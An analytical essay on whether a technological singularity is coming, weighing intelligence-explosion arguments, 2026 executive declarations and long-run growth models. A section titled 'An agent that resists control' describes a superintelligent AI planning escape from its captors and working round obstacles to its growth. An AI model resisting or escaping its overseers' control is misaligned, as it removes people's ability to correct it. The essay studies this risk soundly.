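Vinge compares the singularity to the origin of human thought. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, while people can try solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did the same much faster still would bring a similar change. If nobody could build them, Vinge expected progress in hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate the design of ever more complicated computers.

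Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an AI's growth might be much steeper than anything in human history, because an AI could invest its gains in the equivalent of a larger brain or faster neurons. Agriculture, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could invest the gains in this way. Bostrom likewise suggested that it is hard to imagine the world economy doubling within weeks unless minds much faster than human ones are running it.

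The speed of human thought is a serious problem for accounts in which people do every important step, as Kremer's inventors, Weitzman's testers and the contributors to Heylighen's global brain do. The equations in these accounts may allow doubling times to shrink towards zero, but a real doubling can't take less time than somebody needs to have an idea and try it out. This rules out a finite-time singularity, though physical limits already did.

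It is less clear that the limit rules out a singularity in the ordinary sense. Hardware has kept improving since the early 2000s, although for most of that time engineers have relied on design software that nobody would have called awake. The human limit made this progress more expensive but did not stop it.

Yudkowsky's point about the past also suggests that large accelerations do not require better brains, since agriculture, science and computers arrived without them. The long acceleration in Kremer's population figures, for example, happened while brains stayed much the same. One person can think only so fast, but people can still become more numerous, get better tools, and build machines that work without anyone thinking about each step.

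Slow thinking may even make a singularity easier to reach, because the slower people adapt, the less change it takes to overturn their affairs. If an economy doubled every year, its engineers would have time to think between doublings, but its courts, schools and governments might not keep up. Economists have tested whether an economy could grow that fast without machines that replace human thought, and the answer depends on how essential the remaining human tasks are.

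### The charge of vagueness

Another complaint is that "accelerating change" is too vague to be wrong. Eden and colleagues wanted scientists to be able to treat the singularity as a coherent conjecture that evidence could refute. They asked their contributors what exactly was accelerating, how anyone could measure it, and what evidence would count against it. They also summarise the usual case for a singularity, which they call the Argument from Acceleration:

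1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. This transformation is therefore likely.

The first step is true of some measures and false of others. The third step includes no threshold for how much progress would be enough. Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century has the same fault, since nobody can count years of progress.

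A broad account of the singularity can still be specific enough to test. Von Foerster's population equation, Modis's exponential and Johansen and Sornette's curve for the Dow Jones index all produced forecasts that anyone could check, though those forecasts have mostly done badly.

The prediction of an intelligence explosion may be no easier to refute. Chalmers predicts human-level AI "before long", by which he means within centuries, and adds the condition "absent defeaters", which include disasters, active prevention, and a lack of motivation to build such machines. His caution is reasonable, and he doesn't count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, but hardly anything that happens this century could prove the prediction wrong. Vinge took a greater risk of being wrong in 1993, when he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005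 or after 2030.

The complaint succeeds against particular accounts, such as the TAP equation, whose explosion comes without warning, and Turchin's metasystem transitions, which are loosely defined. That is a reason to improve these accounts, but it doesn't support a rule that every singularity must involve a superior mind.

### Unforeseeable or incomprehensible

For Vinge, greater-than-human minds matter because they make the future harder to predict. He wrote that science fiction writers could once put unimaginable technologies millions of years in the future. By the 1990s, their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". In MIRI's description, the event horizon school illustrates its strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you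 would have to play chess at its level.

The obvious reply is that people have faced such limits on prediction before. No hunter-gatherer 12,000 years ago could have forecast writing, taxes or cities, and hardly anyone in 1700 could have described an industrial economy. Hamacher's model of a chaotic market also produces a prediction horizon without including a greater-than-human mind.

Vinge's defenders can answer that people could understand farming and industry, even though no one could have foreseen them. A Stone Age adult could not have predicted a modern city, but a Stone Age child who grew up in one would probably learn to live there like anyone else. Vinge compares people after the singularity to rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, and a rabbit could never understand a mortgage, however long it was taught. This difference is real, and only a better kind of mind could produce it.

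However, defining a singularity by incomprehensibility draws the line in a different place from these writers. Vinge separates weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a human insight after a thousand subjective years, and he plainly doubts it. By the same reasoning, people could follow the ideas of a fast human-like mind if they had enough time, even though it would leave them behind as an industrial society leaves a farming village behind. Under this definition, weak superhumanity should not count either, so brain emulations that merely ran fast would be excluded along with the broad accounts.

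The future after the singularity is also more predictable than the strong claim suggests. People can predict very confidently that a modern chess program will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. In a 1998 discussion on the Extropians email list, Hal Finney questioned the popular analogy that posthumans would be to people as people are to insects. Writers who accept a prediction horizon also often make predictions about what lies beyond it. Vinge, for example, considers human extinction and a world in which greater minds keep human-level ones as components for routine work.

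Eden describes another challenge, raised by the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that there will be a discontinuity. Chaisson ranks galaxies, living things and machines by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each unit of mass in a given time. On this scale, superintelligence is the next step in a long series and no more important than the earlier ones. That may be true of the cosmos, but the definition of a singularity concerns human affairs, which could end even if superintelligence were an ordinary step on Chaisson's scale.

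### Arguing from premises

An argument for an intelligence explosion can do without historical curves, and this is a large part of its appeal to philosophers. Chalmers calls human-level AI "AI", a machine more intelligent than any person "AI+", and a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse "AI++". The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
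2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that the brain seems to be a machine we could eventually emulate. The second premise relies on finding a way of making AI that people can easily improve. Chalmers notes that ordinary reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it doesn't make children more intelligent. The third premise is Good's argument. Chalmers thinks hardware trends are a poor guide to the timing because software has been the main obstacle.

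Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate why understanding a process is better than extrapolating from its past behaviour. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the number would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, because each neutron was now producing 1.0006 new ones on average instead of slightly less than one. The earlier curves gave no sign of this change, which Fermi could predict because he understood the physics of the reaction.

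This is a good argument against relying on von Foerster's curve or Korotayev's milestones, but a weak one against the broad accounts in general, because several of them, including Kremer's model and the input-output analysis of self-copying industry, also start from a mechanism.

The argument for an intelligence explosion also relies partly on trends. Chalmers supports the second premise partly by observing that new computing products have always soon become obsolete. The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that this thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

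We can't determine by logic alone whether returns shrink like this. Yudkowsky proposes looking at evidence such as the evolution of the human brain, the history of Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. Thorstad directs most of his criticism at the same point. Arguments for an intelligence explosion and for a population explosion therefore both need an estimate of how strongly each gain helps to produce the next.

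Chalmers shows that the argument does not need the concept of intelligence. It works for any cognitive capacity, such as programming skill, as long as increasing that capacity proportionately increases the ability to create systems that have it. He considers only cognitive capacities, but the reasoning does not seem to require that limit. If better robots can build even better ones, and the gains do not shrink, manufacturing capacity explodes for the same reason.

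### An agent that resists control

A superintelligent machine might have plans of its own, unlike a growing economy. Vinge criticises Good for overlooking this, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argues that locking the machine away would not help much either, and compares it to a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. If the prisoner spent what felt like a year planning an escape, the captors would have about half a minute to notice.

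Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing an AI with a nuclear reactor. A heap of uranium bricks won't try to push out a control rod, but an AI that wanted to keep growing might look for a way round any obstacle. This difference explains why researchers who mainly worry about human extinction would want to separate an intelligence explosion from rapid growth. Muehlhauser and Salamon's third claim, about an uncontrolled explosion, would make little sense if it were about growth in the number of patents.

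Eden thinks writers should also distinguish a singularity of machines from a singularity of enhanced people. They usually describe the first as one of the greatest threats to humanity and the second as humanity's transcendence, and he blames much of the confusion in the debate on people who mix the two up. By his reasoning, the word is too broad even when reserved for greater-than-human minds.

Fast growth that involves no superintelligence can also be hard to control. Companies and governments do most of the reinvesting in an ordinary economy, and they oppose limits that would reduce their wealth or power. Yudkowsky writes "agency" where others write "agent", to include well-coordinated groups. Living replicators can resist control without having any goals. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the survivors multiply, and the same could happen with self-copying machines if their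 copies varied.

Companies are still much easier to control than a greater-than-human mind would be. A company consists of people who live under laws, take time to agree with one another and can be replaced, and none of them is much cleverer than the people regulating it. Control therefore seems to be the best reason for having a separate term for an intelligence explosion, but "intelligence explosion" already is that term. Reserving "singularity" for the same thing leaves the other accounts without a name.

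### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 the word came back into use, mostly among people who run technology companies. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that we had entered the singularity, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered it "as of January 1st". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and placed humanity in the "foothills".

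Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest argument in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology as a whole so drastically that people struggle to keep up. Clark thinks this year brought convincing evidence that it has begun.

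Clark quotes Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence but does not mention it in his own description. That description is close to Chalmers's loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, except that AI has to be the cause. Most of the evidence also fits the loose sense best. Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service had more than doubled, that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year, and that the typical new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. This suggests that AI is making it much easier to start a business. Census data show a narrower change, with 20% more one-person firms since 2025 but little growth in the formation of larger ones.

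The evidence from science is more impressive. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by a single unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Clark adds that researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and that AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own. An AI that does this much mathematics arguably has greater-than-human ability in that field, which is part of what Vinge had in mind.

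The core sense requires a sequence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Clark comes closest to describing this when saying that AI is now contributing to its own development. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This would count as recursive self-improvement under the definition in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which includes cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. It may be the beginning of an intelligence explosion, but a large increase in code doesn't show whether each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the next generation, as Chalmers's argument requires.

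The declarations fit the idea of a prediction horizon least well. Clark called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and then told an audience of economists and bankers what to expect, including faster science, great wealth and possibly great danger. Altman expects the singularity to be "hugely positive". Neither could make these predictions if the future were as unpredictable as the event horizon school's strong claim implies.

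Executives have thus returned the word to something like its loose sense, judging a singularity by the pace of change. Whether their account is broad depends on how one classifies the machines. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain, but nobody built these machines that way, and they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The singularity of 2026 is the usual kind if the machines count as human-level minds, but it belongs with the accounts in which technology speeds up technology if they count as unusually powerful tools.

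## What the long record of growth shows

The executives who declared a singularity in 2026 judged it by the pace of change. The longest record of that pace is estimated world output, which economists have extended back two million years. Some see smooth acceleration, which would soon take growth far above anything people have known. Others see long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, and think another jump may be coming. Sceptics reply that most of the record is too poor to support either pattern, and that growth may have sped up only once, around the Industrial Revolution.

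### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for such periods in economic historian Brad De Long's series of world output. Hanson replaced De Long's earliest population figures with two newer estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points and ended in the late twentieth century.

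Hanson first described output as the sum of four exponentials. The slowest starts out largest, and the faster ones overtake it in turn. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But one of the four exponentials seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred three exponentials, combined by the formula

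C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode and y the new one. If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A large a makes the switch almost instant, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The best fit had an a of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

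| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Increase in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 590-fold by 2000 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson also compares the hunting economy with the growth of the largest animal brains before it, which doubled in size every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as those brains. If the next growth mode speeds up by one of these three factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

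The date is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next jump would come in 1976 or 1996 by one way of counting and in 2067 or 2075 by another. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The pattern does not identify a cause. Hanson favours machine intelligence, in the form of computers that replace most human labour, but also mentions nanotechnology. A reader's comment on *Testing My Growth Model*, one of Hanson's blog posts, quotes an earlier calculation in which such computers raise growth from 4.3% a year to 45%. The growth modes therefore belong among the broad accounts only as a pattern, since the jump they predict might come from machines that those accounts do not rely on.

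The projection rests on little evidence, as Hanson seems to accept in another version of the paper, which says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. There are only three ratios, and one of them compares brains with economies. Hanson's equation should fit better than a hyperbola because it has eight adjustable numbers instead of three. The hunting mode also depends almost entirely on the two population figures that Hanson added.

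A test on older data went better. Using only figures up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase in output during the twentieth century, and the actual increase in the series was 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase.

The preferred version has also predicted later growth poorly. Its transition to industry is so slow that growth should still be speeding up. By its published values, output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Hanson's data include an extra allowance for new kinds of goods, which accounts for less than half of the gap. The model also predicts growth of nearly 6% a year in 2026, but actual growth is closer to 3.5%.

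### Roodman's random histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled random fluctuations as part of the growth process, whereas Hanson had treated deviations from each exponential mode as errors. Roodman pointed out that a shock like the Black Death has lasting effects, because a smaller economy produces fewer innovations and so grows more slowly afterwards.

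Roodman borrowed the mathematics that financiers use to price stock options, in which chance acts at every instant. Informally, the model is

growth rate = sX^B + δ + random shock

where X is world output, s is a positive constant, and δ is a constant that covers steady gains and losses such as wear and tear. B is the feedback exponent φ minus 1, so any B above zero eventually gives a finite-time singularity unless a shock or decay prevents it.

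The data run from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion (both figures in 1990 dollars). Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so growth rises with output, but less than proportionally. In Kremer's population model, B was 1.

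To show how much depends on luck, Roodman simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BC. In one of them output became infinite before 3000 BC, and in some it was still finite in AD 5000. The median date for infinite output was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. Instead, he calculated that the chance of avoiding one was about 1 in 10^69. That figure is worth very little as a forecast because it is valid only if the equation has the right form, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far larger.

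Some evidence suggests that the model is wrong. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in 90%. Since 1990, four results in a row have been low relative to the simulations. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly across the simulated range, and one would not predict the next. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

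Leaving aside δ and the shocks, growth in this model equals 1 divided by the product of B and the years remaining before the explosion. If the explosion is due in 2047, the world economy should be growing by almost 9% a year in 2026. Even if it is due in 2063, the late end of Roodman's range, growth should be 5%. The actual rate of about 3.5% implies a date in the late 2070s. The model misses this slower growth because it predicts growth from the size of the economy and ignores recent growth rates.

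Roodman still thinks the result deserves attention, because economists have no good theory of steady growth either. Solow's standard model produces steady growth only because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate. If a richer society also invests more in technology, output in the same kind of model either explodes or decays towards zero. In one of Roodman's simulations, the growing economy uses up its natural resources, and output soars and then collapses. Roodman concludes that long-run growth is unstable in both directions. This may well be true, but a forecast that allows for both a boom and a collapse is hard to refute.

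### How researchers estimate ancient output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying population by income per person, and their estimates of both are poor. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six sets of population figures and found that all of them used what he calls educated guesswork. The sets also borrow from one another. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied heavily on work from the 1940s. McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of gorillas today.

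Newberry considers a database called HYDE the best of the six, though it is nearly identical to the atlas for early dates. HYDE's compilers cautiously put the error at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC. Even these margins may be too narrow. According to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates for the Roman Empire under Augustus differ threefold, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ twentyfold.

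Some of the population figures are based on assumptions that produce the pattern researchers later find in them. Javier Birchenall, who looked back at von Foerster's equation in *Science* in 2026, had examined this problem in *Population and Technology* (Birchenall 2007). He explains that the ecologist Edward Deevey, whose estimates are commonly used for the Stone Age, assumed that people kept spreading into new areas and also lived more densely in each. Multiplying a rising area by a rising density makes population accelerate by construction. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* accuses McEvedy and Jones of the opposite assumption, that population should grow exponentially.

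The income estimates have the same problem. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, found that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person, and used this relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth. This is reasonable if, as Malthus thought, population responds to income. But Kremer's model assumes the same thing, so the resulting output figures can't independently support the model.

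De Long also "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four, because about three-quarters of modern spending goes on goods that did not exist then. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth from 1800 onwards and nothing before. Growth between 1800 and 1850 nearly doubles, from about 0.75% a year to 1.4%. Hanson used this series, so part of the jump in growth that he finds with industry comes from De Long's assumption.

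De Long also published figures without the adjustment, which give the following growth rates.

| Period | Average growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.007% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.11% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.06% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.27% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.56% |
| 1800–1900 | 1.2% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% |

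The growth rate shows hardly any trend between 5000 BC and 1500. Typical output in the last five centuries of that period was about 25 times that of the first four millennia, so with Roodman's exponent, growth should have been about six times as fast. In De Long's figures, it was 1.6 times as fast. After 1500, growth accelerated for more than four centuries, which looks too gradual for a jump, and then it slowed.

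### What is left without the weak data

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who works on the long-term risks of AI, made the most thorough case against smooth acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He then asked what the figures would show if one accepted them but stopped before the Industrial Revolution.

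The test estimates the power of population to which the growth rate is proportional. A power of 0 means exponential growth, and anything above 0 means hyperbolic growth. For data up to 1700, Garfinkel's range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but not 0. Giving longer intervals more weight raised the estimate above 0, mostly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, there was again no clear acceleration until about the Industrial Revolution.

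Birchenall had found similar results. A curve fitted to population up to 1500 showed no hyperbolic growth and predicted fewer than a billion people in 2000. Data up to 200 BC were compatible with hyperbolic growth, but if that trend had continued, the world would have reached its present population around the year 1000.

The full record gives a high exponent because growth is so much faster now than in the past, but a single lasting rise in the growth rate would also give a high exponent. For example, if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by 2% a year ever since, the test would still indicate hyperbolic growth.

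An error in the estimate for a single date can also create or remove apparent acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so yearly growth rose from 0.037% in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the population in the year 1 was instead 250 million, a difference well within HYDE's margin of error, yearly growth fell slightly, from 0.041% to 0.035%.

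Archaeology offers a partly independent check. Researchers can estimate past population by counting the human remains, pieces of charcoal and other traces from each period, assuming that more people leave more of them. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* finds that population grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. This fits poorly with Kremer's account and with Hanson's, in which farming sped up growth. But Newberry cites genetic evidence that farming raised population growth fivefold. Radiocarbon counts may also be misleading when people change how they live, since farmers leave different things behind than foragers do.

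Paul Christiano, who discussed the draft with Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly noise. But he argued that dropping them also removes some of the best evidence against smooth acceleration. The remaining data show slow growth in the distant past, faster growth later, and centuries of acceleration after 1500. A single curve with random variation describes this more simply than three exponentials do.

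Garfinkel replied that a change from farming to industry could take a few hundred years and need not look like two exponentials added together. Crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, also raised population after 1500, which may have hidden the underlying trend. Garfinkel described one of the explanations for a one-off change, proposed by the economic historian Robert Allen. Trade made English wages unusually high, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Invention then began to sustain itself. Christiano objected that a change with many separate causes is more likely to be continuous, unless there is a reason for all the causes to arrive together.

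In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman also objected that much of Garfinkel's draft tested whether growth is proportional to size, when any exponent B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, and that all of them may be over.

Roodman also noted that Hanson's modes could themselves lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts about eight doublings and doubles 150 times as fast as the last, a mode with a two-week doubling time lasts about four months, and the next lasts less than a day. An endless series of such modes would fit into a finite time. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series, and supposes growth would meet physical limits within a few decades.

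Garfinkel seems right about the evidence. The record clearly shows that growth accelerated between about 1500 and 1970, but it doesn't show that this continued an older trend. That weakens forecasts such as the one for 2047, but it doesn't rule out another acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes an "ignorance perspective", in which we trust no particular model but still give explosive growth some probability because growth has risen so much before. History alone probably can't support a stronger conclusion than that.

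### A singularity that has already happened

The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew another conclusion from the same rise in growth, arguing in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and the "long nineteenth century" that followed, and that it was over by the end of 1918.

Shalizi finds each of the usual features of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially in ways that even geniuses could not foresee. Daily life, the environment and people's ways of thinking changed profoundly. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance and time. People also became parts of markets and bureaucracies, which are vast inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding. These systems are not intelligent in the way people are, but they calculate constantly and without regard for people.

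The post is short and partly playful, but its argument is good. The Industrial Revolution has a strong claim to be called a singularity because human affairs did not continue as before. If it was one, a singularity can happen without an artificial mind. Vinge would answer that no greater-than-human intelligence appeared, unless markets count as one.

The end date is less convincing, because world output grew fastest between 1950 and 1970, and most of humanity still lived from farming in 1918. DeLong (2017), the economic historian who compiled Hanson's data, takes up the idea with a longer timetable in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*. In his account, the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns of life that the rest of the world is likely to grow into.

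The economist Wim Naudé also singles out the Industrial Revolution in a 2026 paper, but as the start of a terminal phase of growth. Unlike Shalizi's singularity, which is already past, this phase has yet to end. Both views treat modern growth as exceptional, so neither gives a reason to extrapolate the growth curve upwards.

### How to tell the readings apart

Better evidence would help most for the period from 5000 BC to AD 1500. If independent methods all showed growth rising with population in several regions, smooth acceleration would become much more plausible. Steady growth with a sharp rise wherever farming arrived would favour Hanson's account. Irregular growth with no lasting rise until the last few centuries would strengthen the case for a one-off change.

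Future growth is easier to measure. If acceleration is smooth, the slowdown since 1970 is a pause, and growth should pass its post-war peak of about 5% a year and keep rising as the economy gets larger. A boom lasting a few years would not be enough to show this, because Roodman's model also includes random booms.

If the past acceleration was a one-off change, growth should stay near its present rate or keep falling. *Hyperbolic growth* quotes an argument that this is already happening. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to 3.5%, and according to this argument, nothing similar has happened before. But De Long's figures contain a partial precedent. Growth slowed after 500 BC and did not clearly recover until about 1500, by which time output had doubled twice. A fourth doubling without acceleration would be stronger evidence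 of a one-off change, but at 3.5% a year it would take another twenty years.

Hanson expects a new growth mode to begin as a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate, so the first signs should appear there rather than in total output. Many industries grow quickly while they are small, but almost all of them slow down once they depend on the rest of the economy for customers and materials. A sector that reached a tenth of world output and was still doubling every year or two would be a much better sign of a new mode than fast growth in a small industry. *A note on historical economic growth*, by the writer Holden Karnofsky, also raises the possibility of a transition to a still faster mode.

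Official growth figures would give little warning of a new growth mode. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040, which no statistician could detect, and by 6% in 2041. At today's rate, the 2041 increase would mean growth of 3.7% instead of 3.5%.

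## Whether new ideas get harder to find faster than effort grows

The growth record doesn't show whether growth will speed up again, but economists have also compared research results with the effort behind them. Most studies find that each 1% of progress takes far more researchers than it used to. This is the best reason to expect no singularity of any kind, because new ideas would get harder to find whether they came from inventors, crowded cities or self-improving machines.

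### Jones's equation

Kremer borrowed his more general equation for technology from Charles Jones, who had a puzzle to solve. Earlier models implied that more researchers would bring permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that this didn't fit the record of the industrial countries, and changed the model. In its usual form, the equation is

A′ = δL^λA^φ

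A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A′ is the yearly increase in A, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The feedback exponent φ is positive if existing knowledge makes the next advance easier and negative if the easy discoveries are running out.

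Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δL^λA^(φ−1)

Suppose φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a rate n. L^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^(φ−1) shrinks at the rate (1−φ)g. Growth is steady when the two cancel out, which happens at

g = λn/(1−φ)

Growth returns to this rate whether it starts above or below it. In the long run, growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers is rising, not on how many there are. Doubling the number of researchers raises growth for a while and leaves technology permanently more advanced, but the growth rate drifts back. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth falls towards zero. For growth to keep accelerating, the rate at which the number of researchers rises, n, would have to keep increasing too.

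*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) attributes more than three-quarters of American growth since 1950 to rising education and a rising share of people in research, neither of which can rise forever. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) concludes that growth has been well above its long-run rate for over 50 years and could slow markedly, and falling birth rates make that more likely. But Jones adds that China, India and women everywhere could supply many talented researchers whom the world has so far missed, and that AI might eventually do research itself.

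### Eighteen times the researchers for the same progress

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the difficulty directly. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They calculated the number of researchers as the number of people that research and development (R&D) spending could have hired at the average wage of highly educated workers.

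Computer chips are a clear example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or grew about 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. In 2014, a research staff of the 1971 size would therefore have produced growth of only 1.9% a year (35% divided by 18), which doubles the number of transistors every 36 years.

The same figures can be used to estimate φ. If λ is 1, research productivity is δA^(φ−1), so it falls at the rate (1−φ)g. For chips, it fell by 6.8% a year while the number of transistors grew by 35% a year, so 1−φ is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8. Jones's equation then implies that if the number of researchers had stayed constant from 1971, the number of transistors per chip would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014, whereas it actually grew closer to 3 million-fold.

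The 2017 version by Bloom and colleagues gives the following results for chips and other fields.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | φ, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −6.2 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | −5.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
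| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | −2.4 |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in crops by the harvest per acre, and progress against heart disease and cancer by the years of life saved. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, this had fallen to just over one year.

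The values of φ for different fields are not really comparable, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as useful. If usefulness rose only with the square root of the transistor count, 1−φ would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. The value for the whole economy matters most for a singularity, and it is discouraging. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often just to keep growth steady. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3% a year, compared with the 2% that Kremer's rough values gave. If effort stopped growing, a century of research would raise the economy's productivity 1.7-fold, compared with 4.5-fold if productivity kept growing by 1.5% a year.

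### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity rises by a constant amount each year and never grew exponentially, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

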